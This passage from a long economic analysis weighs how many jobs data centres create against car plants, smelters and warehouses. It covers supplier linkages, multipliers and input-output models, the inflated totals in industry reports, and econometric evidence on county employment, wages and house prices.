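| Intel, Ohio (promised) | 3,000 | up to 15 | 150 | 3.0 |

The ranking of sites by jobs depends on whether they are compared per megawatt or per acre. Per megawatt, Hyundai's car plant has by far the most jobs, and Virginia's data centres have about as many as the smelter. Per acre, Hyundai has only slightly more than Virginia's data centres, which stand close together on expensive land, and the chip plant has more than either. Hyundai is still hiring, and would have about three jobs per acre if it reached the 8,500 it has promised. Meta's Hyperion would have far fewer jobs per acre than any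 of them, with one promised for every 4.5 acres.

The new data centre at Hawesville has by far the fewest jobs per dollar. Computers make up about $10 billion of its $14 billion cost, but even counting only the cost of the buildings, it has 24 to 54 jobs per $1 billion. Even the higher figure is about a third of the chip plant's.

Food & Water Watch exaggerates the gap by comparing data centres with other Virginia projects, which presumably include offices and other businesses that need little equipment. It says those projects needed $137,000 per job and data centres needed nearly 100 times as much. Hyundai had spent about $1.7 million per job, so the average Virginian data centre needed closer to eight times as much per job as a car plant.

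Higher pay at data centres narrows the gap a little. Hyundai's average wage is just over $58,000, so a data-centre job at $100,000 pays as much as 1.7 jobs at the car plant. At that salary, Hawesville's 190 workers would earn as much as about 330 car workers, but the site's power connection could supply more than twenty such car plants.

### Robots, batteries and warehouses

A highly automated factory helps show whether the complaint is about data centres or about any site with a lot of capital and few workers. Hyundai's assembly hall has more than 300 robots, compared with about 30 in most car plants, according to AJC's *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything* (2026). About 500 people still work there alongside the robots, which handle hoses, wires, carpets and trim badly because these parts bend unpredictably. American car-assembly plants employed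 more than 300,000 people in 1985 and still employ more than 280,000, after four decades of using robots. Hyundai's plan to introduce humanoid robots in 2028 may change this, though the company says its job commitments stand.

Extra investment in a factory can also add few jobs. Hyundai and LG promised 3,000 jobs for a $4.3 billion battery plant on the same campus (Fortune (2023)), or about 700 per $1 billion. They later added $2 billion and only 400 jobs to the project (Georgia Department of Economic Development, *Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America*), or 200 per $1 billion. Area Development estimates that a battery-cell factory needs about 200 MW, so 3,000 workers would be about 15 per MW. That is far fewer than at a car plant, but about forty times the best case at Hawesville.

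Warehouses cost less to build than data centres and employ more people. JLARC reports that some distribution centres have one worker for every 650 square feet. At that rate, a warehouse the same size as a data centre with 50 workers would employ about 385. The data centre's payroll would be about $5 million, and the warehouse's would be larger if its average wage were above $13,000. An automated warehouse would have fewer workers, but it would also use little power or water.

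The complaint that data centres create few jobs for their cost also applies to other capital-heavy sites, but data centres are an extreme case. Latitude Media compared them with power stations, which are also expensive and thinly staffed, and found that a 1,000 MW data centre has fewer permanent jobs per dollar than any large type of power generation, even when the cost of the computers is excluded.

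### Promised and recorded jobs

In Virginia, the companies that use the state's sales-tax exemption reported 7,955 jobs in the year to June 2024 and 9,395 a year later. The state did not check these numbers. Both totals exceed the roughly 5,400 promised permanent jobs that Food & Water Watch found in the state's archive of project announcements. The archive may miss some sites and expansions, so this doesn't prove that every company created the jobs it promised. State law also forbids publishing figures that would identify a single company, so a county can't use the state's figures to check its own data centre. By contrast, AJC obtained Hyundai's compliance reports, which show more than 3,800 jobs at the end of 2025 against a promise of 8,100 by 2031.

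A study of 770 data centres in 93 counties found that the number of permanent jobs often fell well short of initial projections, according to Conduit Street.

In December 2025, Georgia's state auditors reported 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 operations jobs tied to data centres, according to GPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster. In January they cut the totals to 8,505 and 1,641, the figures in the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' revised *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025). The new totals are 30% of the old ones because the auditors did not recount jobs but applied Justice and Shepherd's estimate that 70% of Georgia's data centres would have come without the tax exemption, which the first totals evidently ignored. The original figures were gross jobs, meaning all those tied to the projects, while the corrected ones are an estimate of net jobs, meaning those the state would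 have lacked without the exemption.

Most of the 5,471 jobs were not at data centres. Justice and Shepherd put permanent staff at 1,873, or about 30 for each of Georgia's 63 active centres. The rest were at suppliers or at businesses where workers spend their wages. The staff total is a projection from floor area, power rating and type of centre. Companies have little trouble meeting the state's job requirement, which is 25 jobs in a county of more than 50,000 people and five in a county of under 30,000.

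### Why the totals differ so much

Published totals for data centre jobs in Virginia range from 7,600, Food & Water Watch's count of permanent staff, to more than 200,000, in PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States, 2023-2024* (2026). The Data Center Coalition commissioned the previous edition of PwC's study. NVTC, a Northern Virginia technology association whose sponsors include Amazon, gives a total between the two (NVTC 2026).

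| Source | Jobs in Virginia | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Food & Water Watch, 2024 | 7,600 | Permanent staff |
| Virginia Department of Taxation, 2024 | 7,955 | Jobs reported by operators |
| PwC, direct, 2024 | 49,000 | The industry's own jobs, broadly defined |
| JLARC, average for 2021–23 | 74,000 | Also construction, suppliers and workers' spending |
| NVTC, 2025 | 112,000 | Similar to JLARC |
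| PwC, total, 2024 | 201,100 | Also effects that cross state lines |

Some of the variation in job figures is legitimate, because some totals include builders and suppliers while others count only permanent staff. Of JLARC's 74,000 jobs, 59,000 came from the construction phase. Such a total is misleading when a developer quotes it as if it described jobs inside data centres.

PwC's count of 49,000 direct jobs is harder to defend. Food & Water Watch says the previous edition of PwC's report counted everyone in a federal industry category that also covers web hosting, document scanning and other data services. That edition ranked California, Texas and Florida highest for data-centre jobs and put Virginia ninth, although Virginia has by far the most data centres. JLARC, as quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*, found that only 15% of the jobs in the category were data-centre jobs. Applying that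 share to PwC's 49,000 gives 7,350 jobs, close to the number the operators reported.

The opponents' figure for permanent staff in Virginia is about right, and PwC's is about six times too high. Food & Water Watch's national figure of 23,000 is much less reliable because it assumes that data centres everywhere have as many workers per megawatt as Virginia's. That ratio ranges from 0.2 at Hawesville to 1.6 in Virginia, so the assumption could be far off.

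## Suppliers, customers and mutual dependence

A site with few workers can still support many jobs nearby if it buys from local firms. Critics say that data centres buy little locally, and testing this claim requires tracing where their spending on things other than wages goes.

### Linkages and enclaves

A linkage is a tie through which one business creates work for others, as their customer or supplier. The economist Albert Hirschman made the idea famous in his 1958 book *The Strategy of Economic Development*. His later paper *A Dissenter's Confession* reviews the book and the kinds of linkage that economists have used since. A backward linkage is a purchase from a supplier, as when a brewery buys bottles. A forward linkage is a sale to a business that uses the product in its own work. A consumption linkage arises when people spend the incomes that an industry pays them, and a fiscal linkage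 arises when the government taxes those incomes and invests the money elsewhere in the economy.

An enclave is a site that brings in nearly everything it uses and sends out nearly everything it makes. The usual example is a foreign-owned mine with its own railway to the port. Most of the money an enclave spends leaves the area at once, which economists call leakage. An enclave can still benefit its host greatly through taxes, and Hirschman observes that a place usually has to give up some linkages to have others.

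A site with a small payroll can still support many jobs at other businesses. Hirschman cites a study for the International Labour Organization on the more industrialised countries of Latin America. The researchers found that investment in large, capital-intensive industry created as many jobs as investment in small, labour-intensive industry when they included jobs at suppliers and customers. But that result covers whole countries, and few individual counties make anything that goes into a server.

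### Where a data centre's money goes

Companies invested more than $24 billion in Virginia's data centres in the 2023 fiscal year. JLARC estimates that about 20% of such spending, or $4.8 billion that year, goes to construction, and that most of this stays in the state. Local firms clear the land, put up the steel and install the cables, pipes and cooling systems. Another 68%, or about $16.3 billion, goes to computers and mechanical equipment, most of it bought from companies outside the state. Virginia has no major server manufacturer, and even the backup generators usually come from other states.

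Epoch AI estimates that computers alone make up 68% of the cost of an AI campus, so more of the spending probably leaves the local economy than at Virginia's average data centre. Processors account for much of the price of an AI server, and most of them are made in Taiwan.

The table compares a hypothetical data centre that has 100 MW of servers with a hypothetical car plant that makes 250,000 cars a year. The data centre replaces $3 billion of computers every five years and has 30 staff on $100,000 each. The car plant sells its cars for $30,000 each, spends 65% of that on parts and materials, and has 3,000 staff on $58,000 each. Both pay an assumed $60 per MWh for electricity.

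| Yearly spending | Data centre | Car plant |
|---|---|---|
| Computers, or parts and materials | $600 million | $4,900 million |
| Electricity | $47 million | $12 million |
| Staff | $3 million | $174 million |
| Staff as a share of the three | 0.5% | 3.4% |

The data centre spends about sixteen times as much on electricity as on staff. A host community receives little of the electricity money unless it owns the utility or has a power station within its borders. The utility spends most of it on fuel, on power stations and lines across its territory, and on payments to lenders and shareholders.

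Maintenance is more local. According to JLARC, a data centre has hundreds of electrical and mechanical components that wear out and need replacing. The operator needs electricians and cooling engineers who can arrive quickly, though in a rural county they may come from the nearest city.

Hyperscale centres have weak forward linkages because they deliver their product by cable. A hospital that rents cloud computing gets much the same service whether the servers are ten miles away or several hundred. Colocation centres have stronger ties to local users, since many of their tenants want their computers close by. Hyperscale centres, however, seem to have stronger ties to local suppliers. *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets* (Bahar and Wright, 2026) finds signs that hyperscale operators buy fibre construction and network services locally, while colocation centres do not bring such suppliers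 with them. This fits Hirschman's remark that gaining one linkage often means giving up another.

### A car plant's suppliers

In the table, the car plant spends 28 times as much on parts and materials as on its own staff, so the location of its suppliers can matter more than its payroll. If a tenth of the parts come from nearby factories, those factories sell it about $490 million of goods a year. If they pay a fifth of that in wages, they add $98 million to the $174 million the plant pays its staff.

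Some suppliers have good reason to be close to a car plant, because seats and bumpers are bulky and must arrive in the order the cars come down the line. Six suppliers already work on Hyundai's campus in Georgia, and they may account for up to half of the 4,000 people there. Servers are small for their price and data centres order them months ahead, so their makers can be on another continent.

But car plants also buy from outside the local area. Engines, batteries and electronics often come from other states or countries, and the nearby seat factory buys its steel and foam elsewhere. Developing Economics (2019), a blog about economic development, discusses whether Hirschman's idea of linkages is out of date now that companies spread production across the world. The idea still seems useful for comparing two sites, but a town can no longer assume that an assembly plant will bring its whole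 supply chain.

Other factories have fewer local suppliers and customers. An American aluminium smelter runs on imported ore and a great deal of electricity, and ships its metal to customers far away. A chip plant buys very expensive machines from a few specialist makers, mostly abroad. Data centres therefore fall much further behind car plants than behind smelters in local purchases, although smelters still have larger payrolls than data centres.

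### The multiplier

The multiplier is the total local income or jobs created for each dollar or job at the site. Suppose a data centre pays a local electrician $1, and people in the town spend 40% of what they receive with other people in the town. The electrician spends 40 cents locally, the shopkeepers who receive it spend 16 cents, and the next people spend 6.4 cents. With the original dollar and all later rounds of spending included, the total is 1/(1 − 0.4), or $1.67. If people spend only 10% locally, the total is 1/(1 − 0.1), or $1.11.

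The respending rate depends mainly on the town, because a data-centre technician and a car worker on similar pay use the same shops. Data centres and factories differ mostly in how much of their own spending goes to local workers and firms. If that share is $5 of every $100 for a data centre and $20 for a factory, a multiplier of 1.67 raises local income to $8.33 and $33.33. In a town that respends only 10%, the totals fall to $5.56 and $22.22, but the factory still creates four times as much local income per dollar it spends.

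*The Economic Impact of a Data Center Development in Calvert County* (2026), which a Maryland technology association publishes on its website, uses a model to estimate that construction would create 3,769 jobs at the site, 1,740 elsewhere in the county and 617 in the rest of Maryland. For each dollar of activity at the site, the model adds 24 cents elsewhere in the county, which corresponds to a respending rate of about 20%. All the jobs at the site count as Calvert County's because the work is there, but builders who commute from elsewhere will take much of their pay home.

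Job multipliers can make a data centre look better than it is, because they divide the total jobs it supports by a very small number of direct staff. JLARC's consultants estimated that running Virginia's data centres supports 15,000 jobs, of which 4,400 are direct, a multiplier of 3.4. The 4,400 includes only the companies' own employees. Contractors who work full time in the buildings are counted among the other 10,600, and counting them as direct would reduce the multiplier to roughly 1.9.

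The total number of jobs matters more to a town than the multiplier. Even with a true multiplier of 3, a data centre with 50 workers would support only 150 jobs in total, while a factory with 1,000 workers and a multiplier of 2 would support 2,000.

### Input-output models and gross jobs

Most published totals come from an input-output model, a table of what each industry buys from the others. An analyst enters the project's spending, and the model divides it among supplying industries and removes the share that the area normally imports. It then does the same for the suppliers' own purchases and adds what workers spend. Jobs that come from supplier purchases are called "indirect", and jobs that come from workers' spending are called "induced". IMPLAN, the commercial model that JLARC's consultants used, normally divides the economy into 528 industries.

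Such models are good at tracing who sells to whom, but they assume that each industry always buys inputs in the same proportions and that suppliers can always find more workers at today's wages. Suppose a project hires 1,000 local people, and 600 of them leave other local employers who cannot replace them. The model's gross figure is 1,000 jobs, but the county's net gain is 400. If those employers do find replacements among the unemployed, the net gain could be close to 1,000, so gross figures are most accurate where many people are looking for work.

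Gross totals can also include projects that would have come anyway, which is why Georgia's auditors cut their job figures by 70%. Both problems also affect forecasts for factories. Ordinary input-output models also leave out harm to third parties. JLARC notes that its consultants' model does not count possible harm to health and the environment from the industry's energy use.

### The Ohio comparison

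*Comparative Economic Impacts of Data Centers and Manufacturing Centers in Ohio* (Magill, 2025) summarises a study that directly compares a data centre with a factory. Magill wrote the study with James Maples at Vista Site Selection, a consultancy that helps companies find sites and plan their approach to incentives. They used IMPLAN and spending data from the firm's past cases to model a hypothetical data centre and a hypothetical factory, each of 250,000 square feet. The model includes five years of construction spending and ten years of machinery spending. They based the factory on the average of all manufacturing and assumed that energy makes up 40% of the data centre's operating costs.

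| Result for Ohio | Data centre | Factory |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff (assumed) | 80 | 250 |
| All jobs, including construction | 9,691 | 3,712 |
| Job multiplier, without construction | 2.27 | 2.86 |
| Economic output | $2.4 billion | $1 billion |
| Extra sales per dollar spent | $0.81 | $0.72 |
| Taxes in the peak year | $84 million | $62 million |

Magill concludes that a community which chooses the data centre typically gives up nothing and may even gain. But applying the study's own multipliers to the staff numbers gives about 180 permanent jobs for the data centre and 715 for the factory. The data centre leads on total jobs only because of construction and equipment purchases. Such models also usually count one person's work for one year as a job, so a total covering several years can include the same worker more than once.

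The data centre's larger output mostly reflects its larger budget. If the sales multipliers apply to the whole output, the data centre itself spends about $1.3 billion and the factory about $0.6 billion. The data centre therefore spends 2.3 times as much for 2.4 times the output, so its ties to Ohio's other businesses are only slightly stronger per dollar. Even that small difference depends on how much of the servers' price the model counts as spending in Ohio. Comparing buildings of equal floor area also favours the data centre, because its equipment costs far more per square foot.

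The study is still useful for showing that a data centre's purchases come in waves, peaking about every five years when it replaces its servers, so a single good year is a poor guide to its normal effect. AGC, a trade association of American building contractors, reports the study's headline number as "nearly 9,700 construction jobs", although the total also includes permanent and spin-off jobs.

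Scioto Analysis' *Data Center Policy in Ohio* (2026), a cost-benefit analysis that includes harms, gives a much less favourable forecast for the same state. It estimates that data centres brought Ohio $77 billion in benefits and $15 billion in costs between 2013 and 2026. For 2027 to 2034, it expects costs of about $62 billion under present policy, mostly from air pollution and higher electricity prices, and benefits only 4% larger. Nearly all the past benefit is added wages, and Scioto Analysis warns that its results depend heavily on how many jobs it assumes data centres create.

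### The Chamber of Commerce report

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published *One Mid-Sized Data Center Can Generate Nearly $700 Million in Economic Output* in October 2026. It estimates that a typical 50 MW centre supports more than 5,200 jobs a year during two years of construction and 740 a year over the following 20 years. The Chamber ran the analysis itself using REMI PI+, a commercial model that, unlike a simple input-output table, lets wages, prices and migration respond to a project. The Chamber therefore expects the centre to keep 750 additional people in the state's labour force.

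The press release describes the 740 jobs as "statewide", but the summary page, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Community and Economic Impacts of Data Centers* (2026), calls them "local careers". The difference is very large for a host community, since many of the jobs may be in the state's big cities. The number also varies widely between states. For example, the Chamber expects 625 permanent jobs from such a centre in Alaska and 1,122 in Arizona.

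The 740 looks too high even for a whole state. At Virginia's average of 1.6 workers per MW, a 50 MW centre would have about 80 workers, so each worker would have to support more than eight other jobs. Bahar and Wright cite studies by Enrico Moretti, an economist who measured multipliers from employment records. He found about 1.6 extra local service jobs for each new job in an industry that sells outside the area, and he and a co-author put the figure at around 2.5 for high technology. At 2.5, the 80 workers would support 200 other jobs, making 280 in total. The Chamber's figure may include effects that Moretti's leaves out, such as work at suppliers elsewhere in the state, but these would have to be very large to explain the difference.

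In May, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which has a stake in the answer, gave its allies a list of replies to critics. The Chamber suggests citing "4.7 million jobs" when critics say that data centres create few real jobs. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that 4.7 million was PwC's national total for 2023 and that the total rose to 5.5 million in 2024. A national total includes jobs at suppliers in every state, so it does not show how many jobs a particular county will get.

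### What a town and its factory need from each other

A factory that hires hundreds of local people also depends on them. A plant with 1,000 workers that replaces a tenth of them each year needs 100 recruits, while a data centre with 50 workers and the same turnover needs five. The factory's owner therefore has more reason to care about the local college, the roads and the price of housing. The town also keeps some influence after the factory opens, because a hostile council or bad schools can make it harder to run.

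Data centres do have some of these ties. Companies told JLARC that the quality of the workforce is one of their main reasons for choosing a site, and operators benefit from having good electricians nearby when equipment breaks down at night. They need roads mainly during construction and when they replace equipment. They cannot run without power and water, but a regional utility usually supplies the power under a long contract, so the town cannot use that need as leverage unless it runs the utility.

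Future building permits give a host more influence. A company that wants to add a third or fourth building has reason to keep residents' support, at least until the campus is full. AGC cites Microsoft's promises in 2026 to pay for job training and contribute to the local tax base. Such promises show that a company can invest in a town without needing many of its residents as workers, although the company probably makes them more because it needs approval. A host's bargaining power is greatest before it gives that approval.

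The owner of a data centre has also invested a great deal in the site itself. By Epoch AI's figures, about $14 billion of the cost of a $44 billion campus goes on things other than computers, much of it on buildings and power equipment that the owner cannot take away. But the computers need replacing every few years, and each time the owner can choose to put the new ones somewhere else. Car companies make a similar choice when they decide which plant will build their next model.

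### Factories that left anyway

Several of the factories described earlier closed despite deep local ties, including the General Motors plant at Lordstown, the smelters at Hawesville and Massena East, and the paper mill at Jay, which closed after 58 years.

These cases show that a factory's need for local workers does not keep it open once it loses money. Most of them come from a search for closed sites that data centres might reuse, and avoided closures go unreported, so the cases don't show how often such ties save a plant that is only slightly unprofitable. An owner who has trained a skilled workforce does have a reason to try to keep a plant going.

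Strong linkages also make a closure worse. If the factory with 1,000 workers and a multiplier of 2 shuts, the area could lose 2,000 jobs in total, as suppliers and shops lose customers. If the data centre with 50 workers and a multiplier of 3 shuts, the area would lose 150. A town that wants steady employment may reasonably see the smaller loss as an advantage of the data centre, though the data centre provides far fewer jobs while both are open.

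A host community can instead come to depend on data centres for tax revenue. JLARC found that Loudoun County got 31% of its local tax revenue from the industry in the 2023 fiscal year. If companies stopped replacing their computers there, few residents would lose their jobs, but the county would have to raise other taxes or cut services.

### When suppliers follow

Northern Virginia is the best evidence against calling data centres enclaves. Government laboratories and contractors brought early computing firms to the region, and an internet exchange point, where networks connect to one another, opened there in the 1990s. Companies then built data centres close together so that they could share information faster. According to JLARC, makers and installers of cooling equipment, electrical gear, raised floors and fibre have since moved to or expanded in Virginia to serve them. One construction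 supplier and contractor said data centres account for a third to a half of its current projects and nearly two thirds of its backlog.

Data centres can attract suppliers, as they did in Virginia, but Virginia had the unusual advantages of a large customer in the federal government, cheap power and a head start of several decades. A cooling company has little reason to open a branch in a rural county with one campus when its engineers can drive out from the nearest city. Fortune (2026) reports research suggesting that the gains from data centres depend on already having contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers nearby. Campuses that train AI models may also have less need to be near other facilities, since most of their data moves between computers on the same site.

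Oregon's data centres are concentrated too, with four counties containing more than 92% of the floor space in operation, according to *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (Wirkkala, Walker and Ferreira, 2026). Hyperscale companies run 67 of the 111 existing facilities, but 19 of the 32 upcoming ones are "wholesale" centres, whose landlords lease large blocks of space to major tenants. If centres run by landlords bring fewer local suppliers, as Bahar and Wright suggest, the new buildings may add less to the local economy than the existing ones have.

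Suppliers that set up near a cluster also depend on its continued growth. Since most of the jobs tied to Virginia's data centres come from construction, JLARC says the industry would have to keep growing to maintain its present economic effect. If construction stopped, a cooling contractor that works mainly on new buildings would still have repairs and replacements to do, but far less work.

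## Measured effects on jobs, wages and house prices in host counties

Employment records cover all of a county's employers, so researchers can use them to estimate the net change in jobs after the first data centre opened, including any losses at other employers. Simple input-output models cannot do this. To estimate how many jobs the county would have had without the data centre, researchers compare it with similar places that don't have one. Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from how researchers chose those places.

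### Why simple comparisons mislead

In 2026, 92% of American counties had no data centres and only 1% had ten or more, according to Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing?* (2026). Developers look first for high-voltage power, fibre-optic cables and suitable land, and counties that have all three tend to be large and already growing.

Bahar and Wright studied 93 counties that got their first large data centre (over 100,000 square feet) between 2008 and 2024. From 2003 to 2007, before any of them opened, private employment in these counties grew by 13.6%, compared with 7.8% in counties that never got one. The typical host county also had about eight times as many jobs and 30% higher wages. If the gap in growth had continued for another four years, a data centre with no effect on employment would have appeared to raise it by more than 5%.

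In Bahar and Wright's standard comparison of host counties with all other counties, data centres seemed to raise employment by 15%. Applying a method that allowed for earlier growth to the same records reduced the estimate to about 4%.

Bahar and Wright also tried to isolate the effect of data centres by using the number of large substations each county had at the start, since counties with more substations later attracted more data centres. But with this method they also found gains in manufacturing, finance, hotels and restaurants, which data centres are unlikely to cause. They do not rely on this result because counties with a strong power supply evidently grow for many reasons.

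The right comparison group also depends on the type of data centre. *The Contours of the Cloud*, an MIT thesis, finds that colocation companies favour good connections, strong electrical infrastructure and closeness to cities, while hyperscale companies' choices are harder to predict. In Bahar and Wright's sample, the median county with only colocation centres had 366,000 private jobs, ten times as many as the median county with only hyperscale centres.

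### Bahar and Wright's two estimates

In their May 2026 paper, Bahar and Wright used a method called synthetic control to build a separate comparison for each host county. They took the 200 counties closest in employment that had never had a large data centre, and found the weighted mix that best tracked the host's employment before the opening. For example, a mix of 60% of one county and 40% of another might match the host's employment almost exactly for ten years. If the host's employment then rises above that of the mix, they attribute the gap to the data centre.

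Six years after the first data centre opened, private employment was 4.2% higher than in the comparison mix, or about 4,400 more jobs in the median host county. These included about 700 jobs in construction and 500 in the information sector, which covers telecommunications, publishing and data processing. Average weekly wages were 2.8% higher. Neighbouring counties did not lose jobs, so the host counties had apparently not just taken jobs from them.

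Some of the paper's own results suggest that 4,400 is too high. Total employment grew by 5.8% in counties with one large data centre, but by only 2.5% in those with two or more. In a county with 100,000 jobs, a single data centre would have added 5,800, although Bahar and Wright put the usual operations staff at 50 to 200. Counties with one data centre also had no significant gain in the information sector. The host counties probably had other reasons to grow that the comparison counties did not share, such as an expanding city nearby.

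In August they replaced these findings with Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, which roughly doubled the sample to about 1,500 data centres and changed the comparison group. It compared the hosts with the sites of 52 data centre projects that companies had announced and then cancelled, instead of with counties that had similar past employment. Developers had already judged these places suitable, so the two groups should be alike in ways that past employment can miss.

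Over the first decade after a data centre opened, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. Bahar and Wright estimate that this equals roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host county. Wages did not change, and house prices rose by 2 to 5%.

The findings changed less than the drop from 4,400 jobs to between 100 and 200 suggests, because the two figures seem to count different jobs. The 4,400 covers all private employers, while the new figure appears to cover only data processing and telecommunications. The closest figure from May is the 500 jobs in the information sector, or about 290 in the median hyperscale county. The August summary gives no new figure for total employment, so it doesn't show whether builders, shops and other employers added jobs.

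Many of the 100 to 200 jobs are probably at the data centres themselves. In a note to *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (May 2026), Bahar and Wright attribute the growth in data processing to the operator's own staff. They found the largest information-sector gain in "other information services", which includes web search companies and so may also count some of Google's own employees.

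The new comparison group is small, with only 52 cancelled projects, and companies cancel projects for reasons that may also affect local growth. If a project failed because the area was short of power, other employers may have stayed away too, which would make the host counties look better than they should. If it failed because residents of a prosperous area objected, the host counties could look worse than they should. Even so, counties with cancelled projects are a better comparison than counties that developers may never have considered, so the August results deserve more weight.

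### Metropolitan and rural counties

*Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities* (Yue and Zeng, 2026) compared counties before and after their first data centre opened with similar counties that had none. Employment was 0.9% higher over the first three years and about 3.5% higher in the longer term. Wages were eventually 5% higher, but household income rose by only 1.9%. This could be because many of the workers lived in other counties.

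In metropolitan counties, employment rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5%, while the effects on both were negligible in other counties. *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, Georgia Tech's account of its own research, mentions a small fall in unemployment outside metropolitan areas. It attributes the weak rural effect to small staffs and to services bought from outside the county.

Bahar and Wright's May paper found that employment rose 5.6% in rural host counties and 3.3% in urban ones, which seems to show the opposite. But the difference between the two results is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Bahar and Wright also define "rural" as the half of their host counties with the fewest jobs, and a county in that half can still belong to a metropolitan area, as Newton County belongs to Atlanta's.

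A large urban county can also gain many more jobs than a small county despite a smaller percentage increase. A 3.3% gain in a county with 300,000 jobs is 9,900 jobs, while a 5.6% gain in a county with 20,000 is 1,120.

The negligible rural effect is easier to believe than the metropolitan gain. In a metropolitan county with 300,000 jobs, a 4.1% gain is 12,300 jobs, which is very large for an industry with so few staff. Counties that gained several data centres within five years had larger gains, which explains part of the effect. But metropolitan counties are also the most likely to have other sources of growth. Alvarez and colleagues object to Yue and Zeng's method on similar grounds, arguing that companies put data centres in places with good infrastructure and expected growth.

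### Fibre routes and foreign growth

Alvarez and colleagues measured changes in each county from 1995 to 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020, using a commercial database of individual data centres' yearly revenue. Because developers don't choose sites at random, they used instrumental variables, as Watten and colleagues did for electricity prices.

The May version used two instruments. The first combined a county's closeness to a long-distance fibre junction with the growth of data-centre revenue in China. The second combined the county's 1980 share of America's college-educated urban population with revenue growth in the rest of the world. Foreign growth is useful here because events in a single American county are unlikely to cause it.

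These instruments predict the growth of data centres well, with F-statistics between 786 and 907, far above the usual minimum of 10, but they can still give misleading estimates. Chinese growth is the same for every American county, so over any one period the first instrument varies between counties only with their distance from fibre. The second varies only with their educated urban population in 1980, and cities with many graduates then have since prospered for many reasons besides data centres.

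The May version found gains in employment, the number of businesses, total income and house prices. Construction gained most over the shorter periods, while gains in data processing lasted longest. The results for annual payroll were less reliable. Some of these gains may simply reflect the general success of educated cities.

In a later revision, Alvarez and colleagues replaced both instruments. They identify places where the terrain made long fibre routes cheap to build and where a data centre could connect to the cable, and combine that information with the growth of large facilities outside the United States. The new instrument is more convincing than the earlier ones because it does not systematically predict how counties fared before the modern expansion of data centres. The new estimates still show gains in employment, payroll and wages, and lasting increases in house prices.

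Some doubt remains, because fibre often follows railway lines, and land beside a railway also suits warehouses and factories. The results describe the growth of a county's whole data-centre industry over 10 to 25 years, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a single campus.

### Texas

Texas publishes a register of data centres that receive its tax exemption, which gives researchers unusually good dates. Hicks used it in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* to make preliminary estimates comparing employment across the state's 254 counties from 2000 to 2024. His main method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in employment in counties that gained a data centre and subtracts the change in counties that did not. This works only if employment was growing at the same rate in both groups beforehand, so he tested for that in each industry.

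Non-residential building gained about 195 jobs for each new data centre, which was the clearest result. The estimate for data processing was 153 jobs, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero. The information sector as a whole showed no gain. Hicks could not use the estimate for all construction, because employment in the host counties was already following a different trend before the data centres opened.

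Hicks also warns that some new data processing jobs may be existing jobs at companies that government statisticians have reclassified from telecommunications. Since 2010, American telecommunications carriers have lost 294,000 jobs while data processing has gained 256,000. Reclassification could also inflate the 56% growth in data processing that Bahar and Wright found, but only if it was more common in the host counties than in counties where projects were cancelled.

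The published version, *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets: Evidence from the Texas Experience* (Hicks, Boyce and colleagues, 2026), similarly found a short-term rise in construction but no significant lasting gain in the information sector or in professional and technical services. Neither large nor small data centres attracted clusters of technology employers. The researchers think this is because training AI models does not require nearby suppliers or users.

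A statistically insignificant result does not rule out an effect. In a county with a million jobs, 150 new ones would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in employment. Hicks's estimate of 153 data-processing jobs is uncertain, but it is in the middle of Bahar and Wright's August range, so the two studies may differ more in their certainty than in the likely number of jobs.

### Jobs per megawatt

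Corbett (2026), in *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs*, describes an MIT Center for Real Estate study of 1,584 American data centres that opened between 2000 and 2023. Employment rose slightly in the first couple of years and faster after three to five years, until the surrounding area had about 2.74 extra jobs for each megawatt of capacity.

Most of these jobs were in transport and warehousing and in professional and technical services. In *Estudo observa pouco impacto dos data centers no mercado de trabalho americano*, an article on the findings, Buechler and Rolheiser (2026) add security and real estate but report little evidence of growth in restaurants, shops and other local services. This is to be expected, because a data centre's small workforce adds few customers.

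The gain in warehousing is harder to explain. Deliveries of servers and building materials would account for some of it. But warehouse companies and data-centre developers both want large, flat sites near cities, so some of the warehouses might have come anyway.

To make the estimates easier to compare, the table applies them all to a hypothetical county with 100,000 private jobs that gains a 100 MW data centre.

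| Estimate | Extra jobs | Jobs counted |
|---|---|---|
| Bahar and Wright, May | 4,200 | All private employers |
| Yue and Zeng, average county | 3,500 | All employment |
| MIT Center for Real Estate | 274 | Local employment |
| Hicks | 153 (not significant) | Data processing |
| Bahar and Wright, August | 100–200 | Data processing and telecommunications |

Some of the job estimates are in the thousands and the others are in the hundreds. Part of the gap exists because the figures from Hicks and the August study leave out construction and local services. But those sectors would have to gain thousands of jobs to close the gap, and the MIT figure, which covers more industries, is also in the hundreds.

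When a study measures total employment, an error of one percentage point in the comparison group's growth shifts the estimate for this county by 1,000 jobs, many times the data centre's staff. Studies of a single industry are less exposed to unrelated changes in employment. The lower estimates are therefore more credible for permanent jobs, though they may miss some of the building work.

### House prices and rents

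The evidence that data centres raise house prices across a county has become stronger. In May, Bahar and Wright estimated an increase of 2.0%, which was not statistically significant, but in August they updated the estimate to 2 to 5%. Alvarez and colleagues also find increases with both sets of instruments. On a $300,000 house, 2 to 5% is $6,000 to $15,000.

Higher house prices benefit homeowners but may hurt renters. If rents rose by the same 2 to 5 percent, a household paying $1,200 a month would pay $24 to $60 more. Higher wages might cover that in the metropolitan counties Yue and Zeng studied. If the August results are right and wages did not change, the average renter would be slightly worse off.

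*Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (Schar School of Policy and Government, 2025) describes a George Mason University analysis that found higher house prices nearer to data centres. This does not show that data centres raised prices, because both homes and data centres may have been built in places with good roads and a strong economy.

*The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents*, a Princeton thesis (Liu, 2026), offers a better test by comparing homes within 1.5 miles of data centres in Virginia and Texas with homes 5 to 10 miles away, before and after completion. The average effect on prices was close to zero, which Liu attributes partly to the mix of places in the sample.

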